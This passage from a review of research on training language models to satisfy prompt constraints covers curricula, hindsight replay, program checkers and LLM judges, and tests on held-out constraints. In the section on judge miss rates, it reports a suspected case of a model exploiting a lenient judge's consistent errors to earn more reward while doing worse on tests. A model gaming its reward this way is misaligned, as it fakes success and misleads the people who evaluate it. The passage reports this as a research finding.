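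The full method raised the FollowBench scores of two versions of Mistral-7B by about two points each. On IFEval, however, the newer version scored 64.1% after SFT and 60.4% after DPO with the curriculum. On the soft constraints in FollowBench, the small models also gained about two points, as did Qwen2.5-32B, which went from 76.3% to 78.7%. These gains are modest for a method designed for soft constraints, and LLaMA3 improved more on IFEval, which has only hard constraints.

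### Splitting a prompt into shorter versions

Several of the same researchers then applied the idea to reinforcement learning. *Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He and colleagues, August 2025) introduced the method, and *Instructions are all you need* (Ren, He and colleagues, October 2025) extended it to more models. The two papers use the same constraint data and report several of the same runs, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

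They began with 3,000 requests and had GPT-4o add five constraints to each, drawing on 23 hard and 25 soft types. They then made five versions of each prompt, with the first constraint, the first two, and so on up to all five. This gave 13,570 prompts, with 2,600 to 2,800 for each number of constraints. To preserve general abilities, they added 4,501 mathematics problems and 1,929 science questions.

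The shorter versions also provide training labels for soft constraints. Suppose the fourth version of the sky prompt adds the requirement to write for a six-year-old. The answer to that version becomes a positive example of writing for a six-year-old, and the answer to the third version becomes a negative one. A small classifier trained on these examples estimates the probability that an answer meets a soft constraint. During reinforcement learning with GRPO, checkers score the hard constraints and the classifier scores the soft ones. The reward is the average score over all constraints in the prompt.

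Some of these labels must be wrong, since an answer can suit a six-year-old even if the instruction didn't ask for that. Three people ranked the five answers in each of 50 sets by how well they met all five constraints. Their rankings correlated at 0.94 with the order of the versions, which shows that answers to longer versions usually meet more of the full list but doesn't test each label separately. A more direct check compared the classifier with one trained on human labels. The original classifier was right in 85.3% of test cases and the one trained on human labels in 86.1%, so the errors in the automatic labels lowered accuracy only slightly.

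The October paper reports IFEval gains for all eight models tested, ranging from 2.6 points for Qwen2.5-32B to 21.6 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Weaker models generally gained more. This fits the idea that shorter prompts help models that usually fail on longer ones, but weaker models also had more room to improve.

The relevant ablation removes the shorter versions and uses R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. The table adds the benchmarks CFBench, which has 1,000 prompts and uses a judge, and Collie, which tests combinations of rules about words, sentences and paragraphs. The IFEval, CFBench and FollowBench columns show all-constraints accuracy, and the other two show each benchmark's overall score.

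| Training | IFEval | CFBench | FollowBench | ComplexBench | Collie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 | 36.0 | 41.7 | 55.2 | 25.2 |
| Full prompts only | 67.7 | 40.0 | 45.5 | 57.7 | 25.1 |
| All five versions | 71.7 | 42.0 | 49.1 | 60.7 | 27.0 |

The shorter versions account for four of the ten points gained on IFEval and about half of the gain on FollowBench. Both papers call this part of the method an "incremental constraint curriculum", but the ablation removes the shorter prompts instead of shuffling them, and the implementation details do not describe a schedule for moving from short prompts to long ones. The result therefore supports including shorter prompts but does not show whether their order matters.

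The drop after removing the shorter versions also doesn't show that variety in length is what helps, because only about a fifth of the constraint prompts remain and the model sees much less varied training data. Ren and colleagues attribute the drop to sparser rewards. But their reward gives partial credit, so an answer that meets three of five hard constraints earns 0.6. Long prompts are therefore much less likely to leave the model without a signal than they would be if the reward required full success.

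Including several lengths is also not enough without a suitable training method. SFT on the same dataset, with answers from the larger QwQ-32B, raised the model's IFEval score by only one point and lowered its scores on CFBench and FollowBench.

Some improvement carried over to tasks unlike the training data. R1-0528-Qwen3-8B gained 6.1 points on AgentIF, which uses long instructions from real agent applications, and 7.3 on MultiChallenge, which tests conversations with several turns. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, however, lost 0.3 points on AgentIF. Qwen2.5-7B scored 83.9% on IFEval in the August paper and 78.9% in the October paper. The August run probably started from a version that had already been trained on examples of step-by-step reasoning.

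### Counting a failed answer as a success for a shorter prompt

Shorter versions of a prompt made in advance may still be too hard or too easy for a given model. In *Replay Failures as Successes*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) instead shorten each prompt to fit an answer the model has already written. They call the method Hindsight instruction Replay (HiR).

The idea of rewriting instructions comes from older work on simulated agents. *HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019) used it in the BabyAI environment. When the agent failed an instruction, a learned model wrote a new one that matched what the agent had done, and the attempt counted as a success. This is simpler with a list of constraints, because deleting the missed ones leaves an instruction that the answer satisfies.

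For each prompt, HiR works as follows:

1. The model writes six answers. Checkers test the hard constraints and DeepSeek-V3.1 judges the soft ones. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it meets every constraint and 0 otherwise.
2. The method selects two of the failed answers.
3. It deletes the constraints that each selected answer missed from that answer's copy of the prompt and gives the answer a reward of 1 for the shortened prompt.
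4. The model trains on the six original pairs of prompt and answer and on the two new ones.

Take the sky prompt with a fifth constraint:

> Explain why the sky is blue. Use at most 40 words. Write exactly three sentences. Include the word "scattering". Write for a curious six-year-old. Do not use commas.

The four-sentence reply from the first section also contains a comma, so it meets only three of the five constraints and earns 0. HiR rewrites the prompt as:

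> Explain why the sky is blue. Use at most 40 words. Include the word "scattering". Write for a curious six-year-old.

The unchanged reply scores 1 on this prompt. The model now trains on the same reply as a failure under the long prompt and a success under the short one, which leaves out only the two constraints the reply missed. Zhang and colleagues show that this adds a term to the training objective that makes the reply more likely under the short prompt and less likely under the long one. CRPL, the method from the previous section that changes one constraint at a time, relies on a similar contrast.

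However, the new pair does not show the model a reply with three sentences and no commas. The model must still produce one itself before it can learn directly from success on the full prompt. As the model improves, its answers miss fewer constraints, so the rewritten prompts become longer and harder without a fixed schedule.

HiR also has an explicit schedule, which controls the choice of failed answers in step 2. Each answer gets this score:

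score = entropy + λ · (share of constraints met)

The entropy term is higher when the model was less certain about each token. Because it is a sum over tokens, it also favours longer answers. The weight λ starts at 2 and grows by 5% per training step. Meeting four of five constraints instead of three therefore adds 0.4 to an answer's score at the start and 6.4 after 57 steps. As a result, training favours varied answers at first and gradually shifts towards those that meet the most constraints.

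The training set, HIR-16K, has about 16,000 prompts with more than five constraints each. Zhang and colleagues tested three models on seven benchmarks: IFEval, IFBench, CFBench, InfoBench, ComplexBench, MulDimIF and FollowBench. The table gives the mean all-constraints accuracy across the seven benchmarks, calculated from their results.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
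| None | 41.8% | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| SFT on GPT-5's answers | 47.3% | 54.6% | 61.6% |
| DPO | 46.9% | 53.4% | 62.1% |
| RL, reward for full success only | 50.7% | 57.5% | 65.9% |
| RL, reward for each constraint met | 51.4% | 58.3% | 66.6% |
| HiR with random selection | 53.2% | 60.9% | 68.0% |
| HiR with scheduled selection | 55.0% | 61.9% | 69.0% |

HiR improves by three to four points on its closest baseline, ordinary reinforcement learning with the same reward for full success. Between 58% and 76% of the improvement remains when HiR picks the failed answers at random, so most of it comes from rewriting the prompts. Scheduled selection adds the remaining one to two points. Separating the effect of its scoring formula from that of the changing weight λ would require a run with constant λ. Zhang and colleagues varied only the starting weight, which shows that the best starting value is around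 2.

Rewriting instructions also did better than giving partial credit, the more common remedy when a model rarely succeeds. For Qwen3-4B, HiR's advantage persisted when each model had more attempts per prompt, so HiR probably did more than make the model more likely to give answers it could already produce.

The gains over the untrained models look larger than they would on unfamiliar tests. HIR-16K includes data from MulDimIF, and Llama's score on that benchmark rose from 35.8% to 84.9%. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged soft constraints in both training and testing. This favours the reinforcement learning methods over SFT and DPO, because reinforcement learning trained the models to satisfy that judge. The problem has less effect on the comparison between HiR and ordinary reinforcement learning.

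### Whether order adds anything to the mixture

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether the order of training prompts matters in reinforcement learning. The task is to write a document on a given topic. Some prompts include an outline and attach constraints to individual sections, while others apply every constraint to the whole document. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO on the outlined prompts twice, once with prompts ordered from easy to hard and once sampling from all difficulty levels throughout. The two runs scored about the same.

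The contents of the mixture had a clearer effect. A model trained only on outlined prompts scored 80.5% on the prompts without outlines, compared with 60.4% before training. A model trained on a mixture of both kinds scored 89.6%.

The comparison has two limits. First, Goldstein and colleagues point out that their neighbouring difficulty levels overlap, so the easy-to-hard run may not have differed much from the other run. Second, Qwen3-32B scored 69.1% on the outlined prompts before training, and the reward gave credit for each constraint met. Training therefore never had the problem that motivates a curriculum, where nearly every answer to a hard prompt gets no reward.

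Studies of logical reasoning have reached similar conclusions. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) compared curricula with random order for both SFT and reinforcement learning, across several model families and with a fixed training budget, and found no consistent advantage for curricula. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) also tested training from hard to easy. Easy-to-hard training favoured hard problems and hard-to-easy training favoured easy ones, but uniform mixing did better overall than either. Models apparently do best on what they were trained on last, which could explain why the curriculum in *Step-by-Step Mastery* helped most with four and five constraints.

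Ordering therefore seems to contribute little. There is somewhat better evidence for including several prompt lengths, such as the ablation by Ren and colleagues and the gains Pyatkin and colleagues obtained by training on prompts with up to five or six constraints. But in Ren and colleagues' ablation, training on the full prompts alone produced more than half of the gain on IFEval. Separating the effects of ordering and mixed lengths would take three runs with the same number of prompts: one with only long lists of constraints, one with mixed lengths in random order, and one with the same mixture sorted from short to long. Shorter prompts are most likely to matter for weak models rewarded only for full success, since these models rarely earn any reward on long lists.

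## Experiments on how constraints are verified

Reinforcement learning on constraints requires checking whether each answer satisfies them, and a model learns from wrong judgments as readily as from right ones. Writing a checker by hand for each type of constraint is slow, so researchers have used language models to write the checkers and to judge soft constraints. Both methods produce errors, and studies disagree about whether training on soft constraints is worthwhile when the judge is unreliable.

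### Checkers written by a language model

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-play with Execution Feedback*, introduced an early pipeline of this kind, AutoIF, in June of that year. It starts from a short handwritten list of constraints and works as follows:

1. A language model writes new constraints modelled on the list. Its prompt asks for rules about format that a Python function can easily test, and excludes rules about style.
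2. For each constraint, the model writes many checkers, along with test cases. A test case is a sample answer with the verdict that a correct checker should give.
3. Every checker runs on every test case. The pipeline keeps a checker only if it gets more than half of the test cases right, and a test case only if more than half of the checkers get it right.
4. The model translates each remaining checker back into words. A smaller model compares this wording with the original constraint, and the pipeline drops the constraint if the two contradict each other. This removes about 15%.
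5. The pipeline attaches each surviving constraint to 16 user requests from ShareGPT, and the model writes eight answers to each. An answer stays if it passes more than half of the checkers.
6. The model scores how well each answer serves the request, from 0 to 10, and the pipeline drops those below 8. This removes impossible pairings, such as a news article of two words.

The surviving answers become SFT examples. For DPO, the pipeline pairs them with answers that failed every checker.

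Filtering the training data improved accuracy, although the gains in this test were small. Training on filtered data from Qwen2-72B raised Qwen2-7B's all-constraints accuracy on IFEval (loose variant) from 43.6% to 46.6%. Without any of the filters, accuracy rose only to 44.4%.

When GPT-4 produced the data instead, the score rose to 59.5%, a gain about five times as large. On FollowBench, which includes soft constraints, per-constraint accuracy rose from 52.3% to 56.6% with Qwen2-72B's data and to 55.7% with GPT-4's. Better data for checkable constraints evidently brought little additional improvement on soft ones.

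### Two kinds of checker error

Take the constraint "use exactly three bullet points". A simple checker might work like this:

1. Split the answer into lines.
2. Count the lines that start with "-".
3. Pass the answer if the count is 3, and fail it otherwise.

This checker doesn't count bullets that start with "•", so it passes a bad answer with three "-" bullets and two "•" bullets, and fails a good answer with three "•" bullets. The same model writes all of AutoIF's checkers and test cases, and the filters can catch such a mistake only if most of those checkers and test cases don't share it.

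In reinforcement learning, accepting a bad answer is usually a worse error than rejecting a good one, because training makes rewarded bad answers more common. If a checker wrongly rejects "•" as a bullet point, the model can switch to "-" and still do what the user asked.

Two of the examples that Dong and colleagues print have faulty checkers. One is for "under twenty words" but allows exactly 20. The other is for a five-line verse with the rhyme scheme AABBA, in which lines 1, 2 and 5 rhyme with each other, as do lines 3 and 4. The checker instead requires lines 1 to 3 to match and lines 4 and 5 to match, and it compares only the last character of each line, including punctuation. The sample answer's lines end with "bright", "might", "false", "horse" and "course", which is not AABBA, but it passes because the first three lines end in commas and the last two in full stops.

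### VerIF: programs for hard constraints, a judge for soft ones

AutoIF leaves out soft constraints. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, June 2025) covers both kinds. It first compares ways of picking the better of two answers when the worse one breaks only hard or only soft constraints. Generated programs picked correctly in 60.6% of the hard cases but only 13.2% of the soft ones. The judge QwQ-32B, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, scored 31.5% on the hard cases and 48.1% on the soft ones. Using programs for hard constraints and the judge for soft ones gave the best overall result, 58.1%. The scores below 50% probably reflect ties, where both answers received the same verdict.

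The training set, VerInstruct, was built by applying the back-translation method used for Crab to 25,000 prompts and answers from four public datasets. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct proposes constraints, scripts add others on length and keywords, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct writes the checkers. About 22,000 prompts remain after filtering, averaging 6.2 constraints each. Only 22.3% of the constraints are hard. Format counts as soft here because a program can't easily test some format rules, such as a required hierarchy.

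Peng and colleagues checked the checkers by hand and found almost no errors. However, a sample checker in their prompt for the code-writing model does contain an error. It tests whether "huge" appears three times but also counts "hugely", so it would wrongly pass an answer with two uses of "huge" and one of "hugely", and wrongly fail an answer with three uses of "huge" and one of "hugely".

During GRPO training, the programs return 1 if an answer meets all the hard constraints and 0 otherwise. QwQ-32B does the same for all the soft constraints in a single pass, and the reward is the average of the two scores. Others, including Zhang and colleagues for HiR, have since also used programs to check hard constraints and a model to check soft ones. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses Python checks wherever possible and a judge for conditions such as respecting an allergy that the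 user mentioned several turns earlier.

The next table shows the results when Peng and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the verification. The starting model is Tülu 3 SFT, an open model that has had only supervised training. Multi-IF extends IFEval's constraints to three-turn conversations in eight languages, and its column gives the score on the third turn. The IFEval and CFBench columns show all-constraints accuracy.

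| Verification during training | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 68.4% | 40.3% | 63.0% |
| VerIF | 84.5% | 54.0% | 72.0% |
| Judge for all constraints | 81.7% | 51.2% | 70.0% |
| Judge for soft constraints, no reward for hard ones | 76.2% | 52.0% | 73.0% |
| Programs for hard constraints, no reward for soft ones | 74.7% | 46.0% | 59.0% |
| VerIF with Qwen2.5-72B as judge | 76.9% | 48.5% | 71.0% |

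Removing the judge hurt performance most, leaving the model four points lower on CFBench than before training. Removing the programs hurt less. A model rewarded only for soft constraints gained eight points on IFEval, where every constraint is hard, and this was slightly more than a model rewarded only for hard constraints gained. This may be partly because VerInstruct classifies format constraints as soft, while IFEval tests many format rules.

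The developer's finished version of Tülu 3 was trained with DPO on about 271,000 pairs and with reinforcement learning on hard constraints. VerIF beat it on IFEval, 84.5% to 79.7%, but matched it on CFBench and scored slightly lower on FollowBench, which both include soft constraints.

Peng and colleagues also report that the gains extend to unseen types of constraint. Accuracy rose in most of IFEval's categories, but the largest gains were in those that VerInstruct covers, such as length and keywords. This is weak evidence of generalisation, because they used IFEval scores to choose which checkpoint to keep, and some of IFEval's format rules may resemble those in VerInstruct. The evidence for transfer to new settings is stronger, because VerInstruct contains only single-turn English prompts, yet the model improved on Multi-IF and rose from 33.2% to 54.7% on SysBench, which tests standing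 instructions that apply to a whole conversation.

The QwQ-32B judge ran on eight GPUs and took about 180 seconds to score each batch, roughly 80% of the training time. Peng and colleagues therefore trained a seven-billion-parameter model on about 130,000 of QwQ-32B's judgments. This smaller judge needs one GPU and 120 seconds per batch. With it, Tülu 3 SFT reached 80.0% on IFEval and 70.0% on CFBench.

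### Hard constraints alone compared with a mixture

In *Precision over Diversity* (January 2026), Zeng, Liu and colleagues used VerInstruct to argue that accurate rewards matter more than varied constraints. They trained four models with GRPO on only the hard constraints, only the soft ones, or both. Qwen3-32B judged the soft constraints, and an answer earned a reward only if it met every constraint. The table shows all-constraints accuracy averaged over IFEval, Multi-IF, IFBench, CFBench and FollowBench.

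| Training constraints | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 62.0% | 60.6% | 40.7% |
| Soft only | 55.2% | 62.4% | 61.5% | 44.1% |
| Hard only | 57.9% | 64.7% | 62.4% | 46.5% |
| Both | 57.3% | 65.0% | 62.0% | 46.7% |

In the table, training on hard constraints alone ties with training on the mixture, although the abstract says that hard-only training is consistently better. Hard-only training scores higher for two models and lower for two, never by more than 0.6 points. It beats soft-only training for all four. On CFBench, the mixture matches hard-only training for two models and beats it by two and three points for the other two.

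Training on hard constraints alone raised CFBench scores by two to five points, but this doesn't show that the models got better at soft constraints. CFBench prompts mix hard and soft constraints, and an answer must meet all of them, so a model can raise its score by meeting the hard ones more often.

The result also conflicts with the ablation by Peng and colleagues, in which training without the judge lowered the CFBench score. The results may conflict because Peng and colleagues left the soft constraints in the prompts but stopped rewarding them, so the model could learn to neglect them. A dataset with only hard constraints would not teach that. The two studies also used different starting models and combined the verdicts differently. It is also unclear exactly what the hard-only set contains, because Zeng and colleagues describe 22.3% as the share of prompts with hard constraints, whereas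 Peng and colleagues give it as the share of constraints that are hard.

### How often a judge misses a failure

Zeng and colleagues attribute the weak results of soft-only training to the judge. They had three experts label 200 cases, half with hard constraints from IFEval and half with soft constraints from CFBench, and compared the labels with automatic verdicts. The table shows the share of failures each judge missed when it checked all the constraints in a prompt together and when it checked them one at a time.

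| Judge | Hard, together | Hard, one at a time | Soft, together | Soft, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| QwQ-32B | 56% | 38% | 67% | 43% |
| Qwen3-32B | 69% | 41% | 79% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 91% | 70% | 88% | 61% |

Qwen3-32B, the judge in the paper's training runs, missed almost four fifths of the failures on soft constraints when it judged the constraints together. This may also explain why training on hard constraints alone did as well as training on both kinds. If the judge passes nearly everything, the reward for a prompt with both kinds depends almost entirely on the hard constraints. The checkers were much better but still missed 19% of failures, so the paper is generous in calling them "near-perfect". The sample is small, and the percentages would probably shift with more cases.

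*Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared automatic verdicts with human ones on 1,000 constraints, using Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect). For length constraints, judges scored below 0.50 and programs scored 1.00. For soft constraints, agreement was 0.72 in a setup prone to self-preference and 0.85 with a separate model as judge. A judge can therefore be fairly reliable on soft constraints, and the high miss rates above may not apply to better setups.

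To test whether missed failures harm training, Zeng and colleagues trained on hard constraints and replaced the reward with 1 at random, with probability p. Values of p up to 10% did no harm, but higher values lowered the scores. They then estimated the p that would match the judge's miss rate. With that much noise, hard-only training did about as well on IFEval as soft-only and mixed training, which supports their view that missed failures limit soft-only and mixed training. On CFBench, they report that hard-only training kept an advantage at the same noise level, which is inconsistent with their conclusion that it fails to generalise when rewards are noisy.

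Random errors may also understate the damage from a judge, because a model can learn to exploit a judge's consistent errors but not random ones. Zeng and colleagues believe their soft-only model did this, because it earned about 4% more reward during training than the hard-only model but scored about 2% lower on the tests. However, a lenient judge would give higher rewards even if the model had not learned to exploit it.

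They also argue that hard-only training teaches a general skill of following instructions. Their evidence is that the trained model gives less weight to the constraints in the prompt and more to the request, while soft-only training has the opposite effect. They acknowledge that this evidence is only qualitative.

### Dropping prompts that never earn a reward

Zeng and colleagues built a training method on these findings. It starts with a short pilot run and removes every prompt on which the model never earned a reward. It then limits each remaining prompt to one soft constraint, so the judge never checks several at once.

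With this method, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 64.8% on the five benchmarks, 7.5 points higher than with ordinary training on the mixture. The first step alone brought the average to 62.7%, so it accounts for 5.5 of those points. The 13.4% gain that the abstract reports over "competitive baselines" is the gain over the untrained model.

The paper presents the first step as a way to make rewards more precise, since it removes constraints that no answer can satisfy. But prompts with such constraints also give GRPO no training signal, so removing them would help even if every verdict were correct. The limit on soft constraints added another two points and is more directly relevant to the judge's reliability, although it also shortens the prompts.

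The method also cut the time per training step for Qwen2.5-32B from 19.6 to 8.2 minutes (58%) because the judge has less to read. This reduction doesn't account for the pilot run. The method still includes soft constraints, so its success doesn't support leaving them out.

### Precise rewards and varied constraints

Zeng and colleagues varied the number of constraints in each prompt, which they describe as a test of diversity. Scores improved until prompts contained about a quarter of the available constraints, then declined slightly. But a prompt can contain many similar constraints. *ScopeIF* (2026) measured diversity more directly by grouping constraints by meaning, and found that those in earlier datasets cluster around a limited number of recurring patterns.

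Studies that favour variety have changed the types of constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues added 29 new types for training and report better performance. Each new type has its own checker, so the added variety did not introduce a judge's errors. This is compatible with Zeng and colleagues' view, stated in an appendix, that more variety should help as long as the rewards stay precise.

Adding variety is harder when the new constraints need a judge. After SFT on the RECAST data, Guo and colleagues trained the models further with reinforcement learning. Checkers verified the hard constraints, a judge assessed the soft ones, and the reward was the share of constraints met. Averaged over the four test levels, the share of prompts on which Llama-3.1-8B met all the hard constraints rose from 12.5% to 15.0%, while the share on which it met all the soft ones stayed at 70.0%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the hard-constraint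 figure rose from 13.0% to 15.8% and the soft-constraint figure stayed at 71.1%. In these runs, the judge's part of the reward apparently did little to improve the models, although including soft constraints had helped in SFT.

The disagreement would largely disappear if soft constraints help only when the judge catches most failures. The ablation by Peng and colleagues partly supports this, since replacing QwQ-32B with a weaker judge lowered the IFEval score by almost eight points. But on CFBench the score fell by only one point, and even with the weaker judge it was 12 points higher than with no judge. A direct test would train the same model on the same prompts several times, changing only the judge's miss rate, and compare the results with a run that used only hard constraints. A second set of runs could use only constraints with checkers and vary the number of constraint types, to measure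 the effect of variety without a judge's errors.

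## Experiments that test models on constraints absent from training

Many of the gains described so far were measured on constraint types that also appear in the training data. For example, He and colleagues trained and tested on the 25 types in IFEval. A model could improve on such a test by learning those 25 types without getting better at following new ones. To find out whether a model has learned something more general, researchers use *held-out constraints*, types that appear in testing but never in training.

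*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, the main study of this kind, introduced IFBench and the IF-RLVR training method. Pyatkin and colleagues changed one part of the training at a time and measured the effect on constraint types seen in training, on new types, or often on both.

### Three lists of constraints

A constraint type is a template with blanks, such as "mention at least N different person names". Pyatkin and colleagues work with three lists of templates:

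| List | Types | Role | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25 | training and testing | for training, from the Tülu 3 SFT data; for testing, IFEval's own |
| IFTrain | 29 | training only | from the Tülu 3 SFT data |
| IFBench | 58 | testing only | mostly from WildChat |

The requests in IFBench come from unreleased conversations in WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and ChatGPT, so a model is unlikely to have seen them in training. Annotators also checked that each constraint suits its request, since a rule about code, for instance, makes no sense for a summary.

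Pyatkin and colleagues wrote IFTrain to cover basic skills that models lacked, such as copying from the prompt and counting. They describe its types as separate from those in IFBench, but some are closely related:

| Training type in IFTrain | Test type in IFBench |
|---|---|
| Put a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence | The same |
| Use one keyword once and another twice | Use four keywords once, twice, three times and five times |
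| Include a palindrome | Include at least ten palindromes of five or more characters |
| Copy the text between two character positions | Copy the text between two word positions |
| Repeat the request unchanged | Repeat the request with its first word changed |
| Never use a word twice | Use no word more than N times |

The wording of the first pair differs only in a variable name. Most of the other test types have no such counterpart. Examples are using only words whose length is a prime number, nesting brackets five levels deep, and writing every Nth word in French. IFBench therefore measures both near and distant transfer, and its overall score doesn't separate them.

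### The IF-RLVR recipe

The training data come from a simple procedure:

1. Draw a request at random from the Tülu 3 SFT data, a public collection of prompts and answers.
2. Add between one and n constraints from IFEval and IFTrain, filling in the blanks from wider ranges than IFEval uses.
3. Look up each combination in a table of known conflicts, and avoid those that contradict each other.

Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 such prompts. Pyatkin and colleagues released a set of 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each, according to *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), which trains other models on it.

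The model then trains with GRPO. For a prompt with n constraints, the reward is:

reward = Σᵢ (check i) · (multiplier i) · (weight i)

Each constraint's checker supplies its check, and a developer can use the multipliers and weights to make some constraints count more. If the multipliers and weights are all 1, the reward is the number of constraints met. The explanation of the blue sky has three hard constraints, which are the word limit, the sentence count and the word "scattering". The reply with four sentences earns 2 out of 3, more than a reply that meets only one. A run of 2,000 steps took about a day on eight GPUs.

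### Results by type of constraint

The main test used Tülu-3-8B-DPO, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had already gone through SFT and DPO. IF-RLVR raised its IFEval score from 81.1% to 92.2% and its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%. (The paper's introduction gives starting scores of 82.4% and 28.9%, which its tables assign to the finished Tülu 3 model.)

Training raised the model's score by 19 points on the new constraint types in IFBench and by 11 points on the familiar types in IFEval. But the model started with far more failures on IFBench, and training removed only 26% of them, compared with 59% on IFEval, so the skill only partly carried over to new types.

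The breakdown by category gives more detail. The first four rows are from IFEval and the last four from IFBench.

| Category | Tülu-3-8B-DPO | After IF-RLVR | Qwen2.5-7B after IF-RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper and lower case | 82.9% | 92.0% | 93.3% |
| Detectable format | 94.2% | 99.2% | 94.4% |
| Keywords | 79.3% | 95.4% | 93.2% |
| Length | 68.6% | 89.3% | 90.9% |
| Count | 45.3% | 53.1% | 67.7% |
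| Format | 35.2% | 64.3% | 68.1% |
| Words | 7.0% | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| Sentences | 13.3% | 36.7% | 71.1% |

The largest gain was in the words category, which covers rules about individual words. Near-duplicates are also most common there, since the category includes the palindrome, keyword-position and word-repetition rules. The format category is better evidence of wide transfer. Its 14 types include title case, nested quotation marks and an emoji after every sentence, which have little in common with IFTrain's format rules, such as putting every word in square brackets. Tülu's format score still rose by 29 points, though some of this gain may come from IFEval's format rules, which were also in the training data.

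Counting improved the least for Tülu of the four IFBench categories in the table, gaining eight points, even though IFTrain has several counting rules. The table omits IFBench's three other categories, which cover ratios, copying and a set of self-contained tasks.

### How many constraints to put in each prompt

Pyatkin and colleagues varied n, the maximum number of constraints per training prompt. For Tülu, they report that larger combinations gave better results than a limit of three, although IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two. Pyatkin and colleagues obtained these scores with Qwen2.5-7B:

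| Limit during training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| 1 constraint | 71.2% | 48.9% |
| 2 constraints | 79.9% | 53.1% |
| 3 constraints | 77.8% | 59.5% |
| 5 constraints | 79.9% | 55.8% |
| 6 constraints | 85.8% | 54.1% |

Training on more than one constraint at a time clearly helped, adding up to 11 points on IFBench and 15 on IFEval. The best limit is less clear, since scores were highest with up to six constraints on IFEval but up to three on IFBench. IFBench has only 300 test prompts, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of about four points, and the decline from three to six could be noise.

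A higher limit also increases the total number of constraints in the training data, as it did in the RECAST runs with capped lists, so the gain may not come from the combinations themselves. IFBench never combines more than two constraints, so the results do not show whether the model became better at handling long lists of new constraint types.

### Familiar types, familiar values and missing categories

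Three further experiments changed how closely the training data resembled IFEval.

In one experiment, Pyatkin and colleagues trained the model on all of IFTrain plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 of IFEval's constraint types. IFEval scores were highest with all 25. IFBench scores depended much less on how many were included, although the researchers still see a benefit from a larger and more varied set. Training on a test's own constraint types therefore raises scores on that test more than scores on new types.

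Another experiment kept the constraint types the same and changed the values used in them. If the test sets a maximum of between 1 and 20 sentences, training can draw the maximum from the same range, a wider range that includes it, or a separate range such as 20 to 40. Separate ranges consistently gave the lowest IFEval scores. Wider ranges did as well as identical ones and often better, so the final recipe uses them.

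Pyatkin and colleagues interpret this as a test of whether a skill extends to new values, but changing the range can also change the difficulty. Almost any short answer has fewer than 20 sentences, so a model that trains on limits of 20 to 40 will rarely break the rule and will learn little from it. The weaker result might therefore come from easy training examples rather than from unfamiliar numbers. Training on even numbers and testing on odd ones would keep the difficulty the same.

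The last of the three left out one category of IFEval constraints from training at a time. Leaving out length or keywords lowered the IFEval score most. Leaving out letter case or detectable format barely changed the score, and the model still reached 89.65%.

Before this training, Tülu was already good at letter case (82.9%) and detectable format (94.2%), compared with keywords (79.3%) and length (68.6%). The model had more to lose by missing practice in its weaker categories, so skill with letter case and format doesn't necessarily carry over from other categories. The score also covers all of IFEval, which dilutes any drop in the category left out.

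### DPO and GRPO on the same prompts

Checkers can also sort answers into preference pairs, so Pyatkin and colleagues compared DPO with GRPO using the same prompts, constraints and checkers. Five models, including Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen-72B, answered prompts with up to five constraints. Each pair contained an answer that met every constraint and an answer that missed at least one.

The five models met every constraint on only 6% to 26% of the prompts. Of the answers that met every constraint, 54% were for prompts with a single constraint and only 2% were for prompts with five. The models also tended to succeed on the same easy prompts, which left few usable pairs for the hard ones. In total, 31,751 prompts had a usable pair.

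| Starting model | Test | Before | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 after SFT | IFEval | 72.8% | 76.9% | 85.8% |
| Tülu 3 after SFT and DPO | IFEval | 81.1% | 79.7% | 89.7% |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | IFBench | 20.7% | 25.2% | 28.6% |
| Tülu 3 after SFT and DPO | IFBench | 25.5% | 29.3% | 30.6% |

GRPO did better in all four comparisons. Its lead was nine or ten points on IFEval but only one to three points on IFBench, where a difference of 1.3 points amounts to four prompts. The two methods performed about equally well on constraint types absent from training.

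The choice of prompts seems to have mattered more. Starting from the same model, GRPO reached 30.6% on IFBench with these 31,751 prompts and 44.6% in the main run. The difference on IFEval was much smaller, 89.7% compared with 92.2%. The filter had removed every prompt that all five models failed, and those had the longest and hardest lists. Differences in training length may also have contributed.

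GRPO can also use prompts without a known good answer, since it needs no correct answer in advance and the summed reward gives credit for partial success. The comparison leaves out this advantage because it restricts both methods to prompts with a known good answer. DPO may also have been at a disadvantage, because other models wrote its pairs. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, pairs with a teacher's answers barely helped unless they were built around a changed constraint.

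### Starting from a base model

Pyatkin and colleagues also applied the method to base models, which have had no instruction training. These models wrote out their reasoning before the answer, with a limit of 10,240 tokens in total. Models that already had instruction training used their normal format.

| Model | Start | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
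| Llama 3.1 8B | base | – | 88.2% | – | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tülu 3 DPO | 81.1% | 92.2% | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | base | – | 87.8% | – | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | instruct | 74.7% | 89.1% | 31.3% | 45.9% |
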